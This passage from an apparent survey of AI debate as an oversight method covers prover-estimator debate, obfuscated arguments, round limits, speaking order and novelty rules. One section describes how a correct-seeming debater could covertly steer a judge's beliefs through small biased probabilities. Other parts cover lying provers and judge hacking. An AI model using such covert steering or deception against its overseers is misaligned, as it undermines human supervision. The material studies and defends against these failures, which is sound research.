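To stay consistent in the last row, the estimator has to falsely treat two of the six favourable trials as probably mistaken. Even if it spreads this doubt evenly, it must put each favourable trial at about 73%. The prover picks one and challenges its 73% as too low, and a person who reads the trial agrees. The estimator therefore does worse by lying than by being honest, whether or not it stays consistent.

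Now suppose that the prover is lying. It presents 100 subclaims that must all be true, but one is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance, because exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. If the prover picks a subclaim and argues that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 the 99 times in 100 that the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 the one time it is false, so on average it gains nothing. Under the older rules, where the critic had to name the false subclaim, the lying prover would have won 99 times in 100.

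These probabilities are moves in a game, whereas tracked confidence records what a debater or judge reports believing. The probabilities determine the rewards, and the proof requires only that the prover can't tell them apart from the truth.

### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee depends on the stability of the prover's argument. Suppose each answer to a subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. In the nine-trial example, *ρ* is 3.

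Write *d* for the number of times the debate moves down to a subclaim. The main theorem of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a lower limit on the reward of an honest prover and an upper limit on the reward of any prover:

$$\text{honest prover's reward} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}, \qquad \text{any prover's reward} \le \frac{\Pr[\text{its answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

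The lower limit holds against any estimator if the prover has a stable argument and can answer every claim in it. The upper limit holds on average over questions, against an estimator suited to that prover. The margin *η* shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one could.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the prover's strategy is the best one available given that the estimator will make its best reply. If training reaches this equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly, where *ε* is a tolerance that the trainer chooses. To get close to the equilibrium, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

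With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if the prover has a stable argument on all but at most one question in 25,600, and can answer the subclaims on all but at most one in 25,600. Training might well succeed under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

The upper limit on the estimator's work is also high. It contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For nine subclaims, this factor is about 134 million. The estimator must also be able to draw on the prover's abilities, as it could if both were copies of one model. The proof constructs the estimator using a procedure that must consult the true answers, so nobody could run that procedure. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but leaves open whether training would find it.

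A long mathematical proof shows how stability can fail. If a proof has 100 steps and every step must be right, a 1% chance of error in each step could mean that the proof is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 100. Suppose the proof is correct, but the stakes were set for *ρ* = 4 with one level of subclaims. An honest estimator would give the prover the opening reward of 1/16, about 0.063. A dishonest one could say that the proof is certainly wrong and give each step a 99% chance of being right, exactly as it would against an obfuscated argument. The prover knows that every step is right but gains only 0.01 by challenging one, so the estimator does better by lying.

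Setting the stakes for *ρ* = 100 would restore the guarantee, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward would then be only 1/10,000, which is hard to detect among the random draws.

Even without stability, an estimator can defeat wrong arguments, but the debate may also reject correct ones because it can't distinguish between the two. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check, and using the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For software, the prover could supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any single test.

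The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. Its definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the 2026 version instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### A simpler protocol with a matching limit

In October 2026, Li and colleagues achieved a stronger guarantee for the same stable arguments without needing an estimator. Their critic either picks a subclaim at random or shows that the argument is too fragile.

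Fractional block sensitivity measures an argument's fragility and equals the smallest *ρ* for which the argument is stable. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. The critic gives each subclaim a weight, keeping the total as small as possible while making the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. That total is the fractional block sensitivity.

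In the nine-trial example, any two of the six favourable trials form a sensitive block, because losing two would leave only four in favour. The best weights are 1/2 for each favourable trial, for a total of 3. The critic then picks each of the six with equal probability, so it has at least a 1 in 3 chance of exposing a lie about the majority. In the 100-step proof, every step is a sensitive block on its own, so the total is 100 and the chance may be only 1 in 100.

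The critic can calculate these weights without knowing whether any subclaim is true. It only has to understand how the conclusion depends on them. Besides the critic's chance of at least 1 in *ρᵈ* of catching a lie, the main results are:

- An honest prover always wins if it has an argument whose sensitivity is at most *ρ* at every split, and can answer all the subclaims.

- If the sensitivity is at least *ρ* at every split and the bottom claims are all distinct, a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − *ε* needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρᵈ* human judgements.

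The estimator in prover-estimator debate has to suit a particular prover and wins only on average over many questions. The critic in this protocol can use the same strategy against every liar and on every question. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

The limit on human judgements applies even if the checker sees the entire argument and has an honest critic to help. For a proof with 100 parts of 100 steps each, where every step has to be right, *ρᵈ* is 10,000, so a checker would need at least 9,000 human judgements to be right 95% of the time. Better debate rules therefore can't solve the case of one bad step in 10,000 as long as they treat human judgement as a black box.

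The prover may still be able to find a less fragile argument for the same conclusion. Li and colleagues also leave open whether a critic that can solve the same problems as the prover could make better use of that ability.

### Honest steps can carry a hidden message

All this work is about getting the right verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue asked what else a debater could achieve while arguing correctly. Suppose a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but is also trying to convince the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can choose true evidence of danger that also suggests poor maintenance. The verdict will be right, but nobody will have examined the claim about maintenance.

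They call the debater's stated goal its task objective, Φ, and its other goal its latent objective, Ψ. The danger they define is task-admissible latent optimisation, in which the debater chooses its strategy to make the average of

$$\Phi + \lambda\Psi$$

as large as possible while keeping the average of Φ above an acceptable level. The number *λ* says how much it cares about the latent objective. In their main case, Ψ is the amount of information, in bits, that the judge's view of the debate reveals about a hidden fact *Q*, beyond what the question already revealed.

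Holland and colleagues apply this to the version of doubly-efficient debate for noisy human judgement, in which the prover states a probability at each step. The rules allow small errors in these probabilities, so a prover can raise each one by a small amount Δ if *Q* is true and lower it by Δ if *Q* is false.

Their theorems show that if Δ is small enough, the prover's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation itself says yes. Meanwhile, under some technical conditions, the information revealed over *T* steps is at least a constant times

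$$h \times \min(1, \Delta^2 T)$$

where *h* is the judge's initial uncertainty about *Q*. Each step reveals almost nothing, but the information adds up.

But it adds up slowly. In the least sensitive case the theorems cover, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. That is possible in a long computation but not in a ten-round debate. However, debaters who argue in words can choose what to emphasise and in what order, which gives them many more ways to influence a judge. The theorems don't measure how much they could convey this way.

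Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. A 256-step window is enough to catch a steady bias at the upper end of the range that the original rules miss. A prover with that bias would then win at most one time in 150, while an unbiased prover with a right answer would still win at least three times in five. Smaller biases need longer windows, and the judge has to check more steps. The remedy also covers only this way of passing information, so a judge who reaches the right verdict may still hold other beliefs that the debater chose.

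### Do real questions have stable arguments?

Both new protocols stop a liar from winning with an argument whose error nobody can find. Barnes and Christiano also wanted a way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are equally long and fragile, so that a model could get credit for whatever it knows. Neither protocol can do this, so a model that knows the right answer but can support it only with a fragile argument may get no more reward than a liar.

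How much this matters depends on how often models can find a stable argument and answer all its parts. Scientific and legal questions often rest on many pieces of evidence, and according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, *ρ* should be small for them. But these arguments usually have some indispensable premises, such as that the trials measured the right outcome, and each one adds 1 to the sensitivity. With one such premise, the nine-trial argument's sensitivity rises from 3 to 4, and with 20 it rises to 23. Over three levels, the critic's guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one run would be 1 in 64 with one such premise and 1 in 12,167 with 20.

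Nobody appears to have measured how many of the real questions that matter to supervisors fall under these guarantees. Any safety case built on debate would need that number. To estimate it, researchers could ask models to argue for answers already known to be right, calculate how sensitive the arguments are, and test whether the models can answer every subclaim.

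## How many rounds, and in what order

In the halving game, the size of the dispute determines the number of rounds, but people who run debates between language models usually pick a small number in advance, often between two and five. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that almost every published system has a fixed limit, which prevents endless discussion.

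Limiting the number of rounds reduces the computation a debate needs, which grows faster than the number of rounds if the debaters reread the transcript before each turn. Two debaters who alternate 100-word turns read a total of 1,500 words over three rounds and 6,600 over six.

A limit on rounds also ends circular exchanges. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave each other feedback for one to five rounds. Their final answers were most accurate, at 79.7%, after a single round. Llama 3 did worse in longer exchanges, mostly because it got stuck in loops.

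The limit on turns determines who speaks last. When a proposer and a critic alternate, a two-turn debate ends with an unanswered critique, and a three-turn debate with an unanswered rebuttal from the proposer. The last speaker can make a false claim that the opponent has no chance to correct, which gives the critic an advantage in a two-turn debate.

### Speaking first, last or at the same time

In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both write at the same time, without seeing each other's current turn. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that sequential ones could bias the judge towards the second speaker. Simultaneous turns allow fewer replies, however. Over three rounds, each debater can respond to the other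 only twice, and both final statements go unanswered.

In consensus debate, the first speaker can have the advantage instead. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds, using ten pairings of models. When the strong and weak models had disagreed beforehand and the group settled on one of their two answers, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Overall accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%. Prompting the strong model to be less agreeable when it spoke last restored nearly half of its lost influence and raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

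More rounds may reduce the first speaker's influence. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models debated political topics in all six possible orders. Early in the debates, speaking order affected the attitudes they expressed about abortion, climate change and gun violence, but these differences had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. This finding is about the debaters' attitudes, so a judge could still be swayed by whoever spoke first.

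Models also differ in which format suits them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compared debaters using Elo ratings, which rank players by wins and losses. GPT-4o was more persuasive in simultaneous debates and Gemini 2.0 Flash in sequential ones, but the overall ranking of models was similar in both formats.

Since the bias can favor either the first or the second speaker, a supervisor using sequential turns could run each debate twice with the order swapped and treat a verdict that changes as unreliable, though this doubles the compute required.

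### What a critique and a rebuttal add

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment tested how each extra turn affects a proposer under pressure to win the judge's approval. Training a model for every variant would have been expensive, so they used best-of-N sampling, which generates several outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more outputs has some of the same effects as training for longer, including the risk of judge hacking.

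They built a game tree for each question:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
3. The proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
4. The judge reads each of the 50,000 resulting debates and says whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", as a share of the total it gives to "yes" and "no".

The researchers then work backwards through the tree. They select rebuttals that raise the judge's score, critiques that lower it, and finally the solutions that hold up best. If the *N* outputs in a pool are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), drawing *n* of them with replacement and keeping the best one selects the output ranked *r* with probability

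$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of selection when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. The researchers can therefore increase the pressure on either side separately by raising *n*, without generating new text. Building the tree still took about 52,500 calls to the debaters and cost about $500 per question.

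In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters, and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model, was the judge. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Gould and colleagues chose questions that Sonnet solved in 5% to 60% of attempts. Overfitting to the judge would show up as rising approval for the selected solutions while their accuracy fell.

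| Task | Judge alone | With a critique | With a critique and a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Overfitting | Less overfitting, higher accuracy | Accuracy rises further |
| Grid puzzles | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Higher accuracy | Accuracy rises further |
| Lean proofs | Overfitting | Less overfitting, higher accuracy | Accuracy falls, approval rises |

The extra turns might have helped just by adding more text. To test this, Gould and colleagues let the proposer think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean proofs. The researchers suggest that writing these proofs depends more on long, uninterrupted reasoning. The rebuttal also made the judge more willing to accept faulty proofs. In practice, debate isn't needed to settle whether a Lean proof is valid, because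 the software can check it.

Optimising the critic by selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's score made no clear difference compared with using ordinary critiques from the same model. The same was true of rebuttals. In a follow-up analysis, generating more critiques helped mainly when their scores were averaged. Selecting the most damaging ones added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

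Training a critic may still be useful despite this result. Ordinary critiques and rebuttals had already brought accuracy close to its ceiling in some settings, and the estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge distrusted them. On individual programming problems, stronger critiques helped when they contained a counterexample.

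One of these problems asked how many moves a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. A weak critique found no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. A stronger critique tried a star with two arms of length one and claimed the answer was 4, where the formula gave 6. The judge then scored it 0. The judge was right to reject the formula, but did so because of a miscalculated counterexample. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one move to reach the first end, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other end.

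The judge had to answer in one word without reasoning first, which may explain why it missed this. Letting it reason first on the programming problems did not change the main results. Best-of-N treats every question separately, so it can't show whether a trained proposer would learn a trick that fools the judge on all of them.

### Gains and losses by round

Most of the benefit also comes early in other studies. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used judged debate to assess the safety of model outputs. It measured agreement with the correct labels using kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.72 after five.

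Results from consensus debate look similar. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026), teams of models turned written business problems into mathematical ones that software could solve. On one set of difficult problems, accuracy rose from 54.1% with no debate to 79.3% after one round. But the paper reports the same two scores for GPT-4o on its own and for a single GPT-4o team with access to stored solutions, so much of the first-round gain may have come from the stored solutions. Later rounds raised accuracy from 71% to 74% on another difficult set and lowered it slightly on an easy one.

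The first round can also produce agreement without making the group more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from different companies whether computer programs were correct. The models first answered separately, then saw each other's verdicts and short extracts of each other's reasoning. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable answer in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

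Asking the models to reconsider without seeing any other verdicts produced 80% of this increase in unanimity. Showing them the others' verdicts without reasons produced 92%, so the arguments contributed little. Before the debate, at least one model dissented on about two thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. A supervisor who wants to use disagreement as a warning sign therefore needs to collect independent answers before the models see each other's.

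Even when accuracy changes little, a debate may have corrected some answers and spoiled others. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted both. Three copies of one model answered each question independently and then debated it for three rounds. In one run of 200 questions, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, but the debate had overturned six correct majorities and corrected five wrong ones.

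Across 6,925 debates involving several models, 253 correct majorities became wrong, and 59% of these collapses began in the first round. In the 6,525 debates between locally run models, keeping the initial vote instead of debating would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. Skipping the debate would be worthwhile only if a collapse did more than 3.2 times as much harm as a correction did good.

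How often debate overturns a correct majority varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B changed their answers at nearly the same rate, but debate overturned 2.2% of Sonnet's correct majorities and 8.5% of Llama's. For one Qwen model, it overturned 47.6%. A supervisor would have to measure these rates for each model before deciding whether a debate is likely to help.

Li, Liu and Yuen also compared debate with letting each copy revise its answer alone. When they counted ties as wrong, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate. When they gave ties partial credit, it ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. Much of debate's apparent advantage therefore came from breaking ties.

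### Stopping early

A fixed limit allows as many rounds for an easy question as for a hard one. An adaptive rule could end the debate when further discussion seems pointless, but in practice it is hard to improve on a short fixed limit.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, had eight copies of GPT-4o mini debate questions from five benchmarks. Stopping after round three, which allowed two exchanges, gave an average accuracy of 77.3% and used about 12,400 tokens (short pieces of text) per question. Continuing to round 14 gave 76.9% and used 57,400. Stopping when disagreement was low and the majority answer was stable gave 77.2% and used 18,600. With GPT-4.1 on arithmetic problems, however, accuracy rose from 91.3% after round three to 96.0% after round 14.

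Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, took a more formal approach using a test developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. After each round *r*, a judge gives a score *s*ᵣ between 0 and 1 for how closely the debaters' positions agree. Past debates supply two probability distributions for this score, *f*₁ for debaters who have converged and *f*₀ for debaters who haven't. After *R* rounds, the evidence for convergence is

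$$L_R = \prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

The debate ends with a finding of convergence if

$$L_R \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

and with a finding of no convergence if

$$L_R \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Otherwise it continues until it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Here *α* is the acceptable chance of declaring convergence when there is none, and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing convergence when it has occurred.

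With both error rates set at 5%, the upper threshold is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the lower one is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The debate therefore stops once the scores are at least 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. With one pair of distributions that Morandi uses for illustration, a first-round score of 0.65 is about 4.5 times as likely if the debaters have converged as if they have not, so the debate continues. A second-round score of 0.70 is about 8.5 times as likely. The product is about 38, which exceeds 19, so the debate stops.

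The error rates hold only if the scores in different rounds are independent, which is unlikely when debaters build on earlier rounds. In Morandi's simulations, strong correlation between rounds raised the error rates to about 7%, which is still tolerable. The rule performed worse in real debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Method | Arithmetic: accuracy | Arithmetic: calls per question | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: calls per question |
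|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Wald's test | 97.0% | 4 | 94.2% | 32 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. A vote without debate used the least compute on both tasks, so even where the test worked, it mostly saved compute on unnecessary debates.

On the general-knowledge questions, the test almost always ran to its maximum of eight rounds because the judge's score measures agreement, which didn't indicate whether the group was right. In the debates used to set up the test, the average score was 0.95 when the final answer was wrong and 0.93 when it was right. Morandi discovered this by using an answer key to fit the two distributions, but a supervisor usually won't have one. If the distributions were fitted only to agreement, the test would quickly stop a debate in which all the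 models made the same error.

The rule also can't be applied directly to a judged debate in which the debaters must defend opposing answers, because they never converge. A designer could replace the agreement score with a measure of the judge's confidence, but would still have to check how often that confidence was justified.

### Why one critique often does most of the work

In theory, extra rounds let a judge settle much larger questions, but in these experiments the first critique or exchange often brings most of the benefit. The evidence on rebuttals is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, while Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped during training when the judge was weak.

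The theory and the experiments conflict less than they seem to. Cross-examination needs only one exchange when the critic can search a complete written argument. A short computer program is complete in the same way, and a capable critic can often find an input on which it fails. So the theory would also predict that one good critique is often enough for such a task.

Most of the experiments also lack the halving game's main feature, that each round makes the disputed claim smaller. Their debaters usually keep defending or revising the same answer, which may leave the judge's task as hard as before. Gould and colleagues plan to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler claims. Until such protocols are tested, the small gains from later rounds are weak evidence against deep debate.

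One critique is a sensible default when the answer is written out in full and short enough for a critic to search. A rebuttal is worth adding if the judge is weak or critics often raise false objections. A longer debate makes sense when the judge can't check the disputed claim and each round narrows it.

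## Requiring new reasoning in every turn

A debater who has run out of evidence may still persuade by repeating itself. Suppose a judge is 50% confident in an answer and hears an argument that is twice as likely to be available if the answer is right as if it is wrong. A careful judge would move to 67% and stay there if the debater then rephrased the argument twice. A judge who treated each version as new evidence would reach 89%. Requiring new reasoning is meant to protect less careful judges, as well as debaters who might concede a claim because they keep hearing it.

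### Why exchanging answers doesn't raise accuracy

*Debate or Vote*, by Choi, Zhu and Li, puts this worry into mathematical form. In their model of consensus debate, agents learn only which answers the others gave. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it heard give that answer, usually including itself. If the right answer has weight *a*, the wrong answers have total weight *b*, and *c* of the *n* answers it hears are right, its belief in the right answer becomes

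$$p' = \frac{a + c}{a + b + n}$$

A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. Choi, Zhu and Li prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever the average belief of the agents it hears equals its own. This is because an agent with belief *p* that hears *n* answers expects *np* of them to be right. Adding *np* to its count of right answers, *a*, and *n* to its total count leaves the share of right answers at *p*.

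Take two agents who each hear both answers. They start with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, so each believes the right answer with probability 2/3.

| Right answers in round one | Chance | Belief after round one | Possible beliefs after round two | Average after round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/9 | 40% | 29%, 43% or 57% | 40% |
| 1 | 4/9 | 60% | 43%, 57% or 71% | 60% |
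| 2 | 4/9 | 80% | 57%, 71% or 86% | 80% |

The beliefs average 67% after round one and again after round two, when weighted by how likely each is. Beliefs can still change a lot within a single debate. In the bottom row, both agents go from 67% to 80% certain only because they heard each other agree.

In experiments with five copies of a model, Choi, Zhu and Li found that the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round. Locking in an agent's answer as soon as it was right raised one Qwen model's accuracy on formal logic questions after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%, but this method needs an answer key. Two methods that used the majority answer instead of a key raised the same model's average over seven benchmarks from 70.8% to about 75%, which was still below the 76.9% from a vote without any debate.

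The model leaves out the arguments, so a good new argument could break the martingale. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), more varied starting answers improve the odds of success but leave the martingale intact. In the same paper, weighting answers by confidence makes belief in the right answer rise on average, if confidence tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion to the model. Belief in the right answer then rises if the critique gives that answer more weight than the agent already does.

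New arguments have to meet the same condition, so they help only if they favour the right answer more often than the agents already do. Suppose that in round one both agents also hear one new argument, which adds 1 to the weight of whichever answer it favours. If it favours the right answer 90% of the time, their average belief in it rises from 67% to 71%. If it does so only half the time, the average falls to 64%. A rule that checks only for novelty can't ensure that new arguments meet this condition.

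### Ways to enforce the rule

The simplest method is an instruction in the prompt. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) includes a prompt that requires each turn to introduce at least one new argument, example, causal mechanism, trade-off or effect on some group, and allows debaters to return to an earlier point only to extend it. A debater could satisfy this instruction with a trivial example or an unrelated complaint. The unrelated complaint is the more serious problem, because Irving and colleagues wanted debaters who switch arguments to lose, and this rule gives a dishonest debater an excuse to switch. Another version tells debaters to address the most important unresolved disagreement and add a new argument. This makes changing the subject harder, but someone still has to decide whether the turn complied.

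In *Tree-of-Debate* (2025), models argue over the merits of scientific papers, and a moderator considers whether their arguments have developed enough, or introduced new or deeper concepts, to justify further debate. A debater could try to fool such a moderator by giving an old point a new name.

A program can check each turn by converting it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rejecting turns whose embeddings are too close to earlier ones. But "the trial had 40 patients" and "the trial had 400 patients" have similar embeddings, so the program could reject a correction that might decide the debate. It would also accept an irrelevant remark about the weather. Counting shared words has the same weakness, and a debater can get around it by using synonyms.

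Requiring debaters to label each move by type makes them state what a new point does. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording arguments that sorts claims by type and attaches standard questions to common patterns of argument. One example is the claim that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them score higher in mathematics. The questions include whether family income explains both, whether schools steer pupils who are good at mathematics towards music, and whether giving more pupils lessons would raise their scores. A novelty rule could require each turn to address a question that is still open. A debater could still work through the list making weak points, and Chang and Chang warn that rewarding a system for considering more alternatives could encourage junk ones.

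When the debate is about a text, the rule could require each turn to quote a passage that nobody has quoted yet. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, used exact matching to check their debaters' quotations. Exact matching catches invented quotations, but not real ones that are irrelevant or taken out of context. It also doesn't help when the dispute is about reasoning that no text settles.

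The strictest option is a ledger that counts only evidence that has passed an audit. Chang and Chang use one to measure how much of a change in belief coincided with new evidence. If *b*ₜ is the belief after turn *t*, their warranted convergence ratio is

$$\text{WCR} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{turns with new evidence}} |b_t - b_{t-1}|}{\sum_{\text{all } t} |b_t - b_{t-1}|}$$

Suppose a judge's confidence moves from 0.50 to 0.70 after a turn with new evidence, to 0.85 after a turn without any, and back to 0.80 after another turn with new evidence. The total movement is 0.40, of which 0.25 came with new evidence, so the ratio is 0.625.

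A debater could inflate this ratio by attaching a minor fact to every piece of rhetoric, because all the movement in a turn would then count as warranted. Chang and Chang suggest a further check that might expose this. Someone removes parts of the record, and a judge decides the case again. The verdict should change if decisive evidence was removed, but not if only rhetoric was. They leave experiments to future work. Any ledger also depends on its auditor, which may be no better at checking evidence than the judge.

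### How much new material debaters produce

Without a rule requiring new reasoning, later turns may add very little. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, playing a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, decide whether a supplied text supported a claim. They answered independently, read one another's arguments and answered again, and a fixed rule combined their verdicts. Ji used 1,950 examples from six datasets and ran each in all six speaking orders.

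Ji measured novelty as the embedding distance between an agent's second-round argument and the first-round arguments, where 0 means nothing new. Across about 61,000 observations, the median was 0.068 and the mean was 0.108, and 5% of arguments scored above 0.347. A rule requiring a score of at least 0.07 would have rejected about half of all second-round arguments. Second-round arguments were closer to the peers' first arguments (median distance 0.088) than to the agent's own (0.145). The agents may have been borrowing from one another, although two peers also provide more text for an argument to resemble.

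In a separate sample of 3,000 arguments, informativeness, which Ji treats as a sign of new material, had a weak negative correlation with correctness (−0.207), accounting for about 4% of the variation. This doesn't show that new material caused errors, and Ji suggests that agents produce more of it on difficult examples. Even so, a supervisor who rewarded novelty on this measure would have favored arguments that were slightly more likely to be wrong.

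Confidence was not a much better guide to whether a verdict was right. An agent's confidence in round two correlated at 0.69 with its confidence in round one, but at only 0.10 with whether it was right. Verdicts with a stated confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, while those at 0.9 or above were right about 58% of the time. Choosing the more confident verdict from a pair with one right and one wrong would find the right one 53.5% of the time in round one and 60.6% in round two, compared with 50% for guessing.

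Ji concludes that the panel differed from a single model mostly in how readily it accepted claims. On one dataset the panel was 8.5 points more accurate, mainly because it recognised 18 points more of the supported claims. On another it was 4.4 points less accurate. The single model was GPT-5 mini, so these differences could come from the debate or from the use of a different model. When Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model instead, the panel was slightly less accurate on the first dataset.

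An exchange can be useful even when it adds little that is new. On one dataset, agents that could see the previous round reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for agents that couldn't. The previous round may have helped by drawing their attention to something already in the text.

A rule requiring new reasoning could have done the same, but it couldn't have given these agents evidence that none of them had. In a follow-up, Ji rewrote the agents' instructions in seven ways and tested the new versions on 120 examples. The best version corrected seven errors, all by giving a verdict where the original panel had abstained. Another 49 examples stayed wrong under every version.

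Debaters may also become more alike when they read each other's arguments. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three open-weight models discuss how world events might affect inflation, and scored how few words their responses shared on a scale from 0 to 1. All three forms of debate scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower than when the models answered separately. The study covered only 20 events, and different words can express the same argument.

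### Different information matters more than forced opposition

An argument might influence a debater only because it adds more text to read. To test this, Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models rate their own earlier positions from 1 to 7 after reading either a peer's argument or neutral filler of about the same length. When the two sides mildly disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B rated its position 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Another model, Inkling, showed little difference, with ratings of 6.97 and 6.84. The content of an argument can therefore have an effect beyond that of the added text, but not on every model.

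Even then, debaters rarely changed their answers. In pairs, they did so in about 4% to 5% of turns. When Qian privately instructed one debater to oppose the other, the debater facing opposition changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. In one exchange, a model changed its answer after its peer pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which the model had not considered.

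Qian suggests giving debaters different information, environments or tools, but has not tested whether this works. The questions were about opinions, so the results can't show whether models improved their answers by changing them. Researchers could use the same design to study repetition directly, by replacing the filler with a restatement of an argument the model has already read.

Instead of asking debaters for new arguments, a system can filter out repetitive ones before others read them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, had a separate model select the responses that disagreed most with one another and with the majority, and pass them on unchanged. Their justification is that similar responses carry less information. If the errors in *n* responses have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth roughly

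$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent responses. In Ji's panel the average correlation between the agents' errors was about 0.67, so by this formula three agents were worth about 1.3.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their filter on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, taking the best result from two rounds. Average accuracy was usually one to three points higher than with the next-best method. Diversity explains only part of the improvement over ordinary debate. On arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.3% in ordinary debate, 73.0% when the filter kept similar answers and 79.7% when it kept different ones. The difference between the two versions of the filter was not much larger than the variation between runs.

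Filtering therefore seems to help consensus debate a little, at least with small models. Filtering a debate before a judge reads it would be riskier, because the filter could remove a point the judge needed. Filtering also can't make debaters look for anything new, because it only selects from what they have already written.

### When a debater has nothing true left to add

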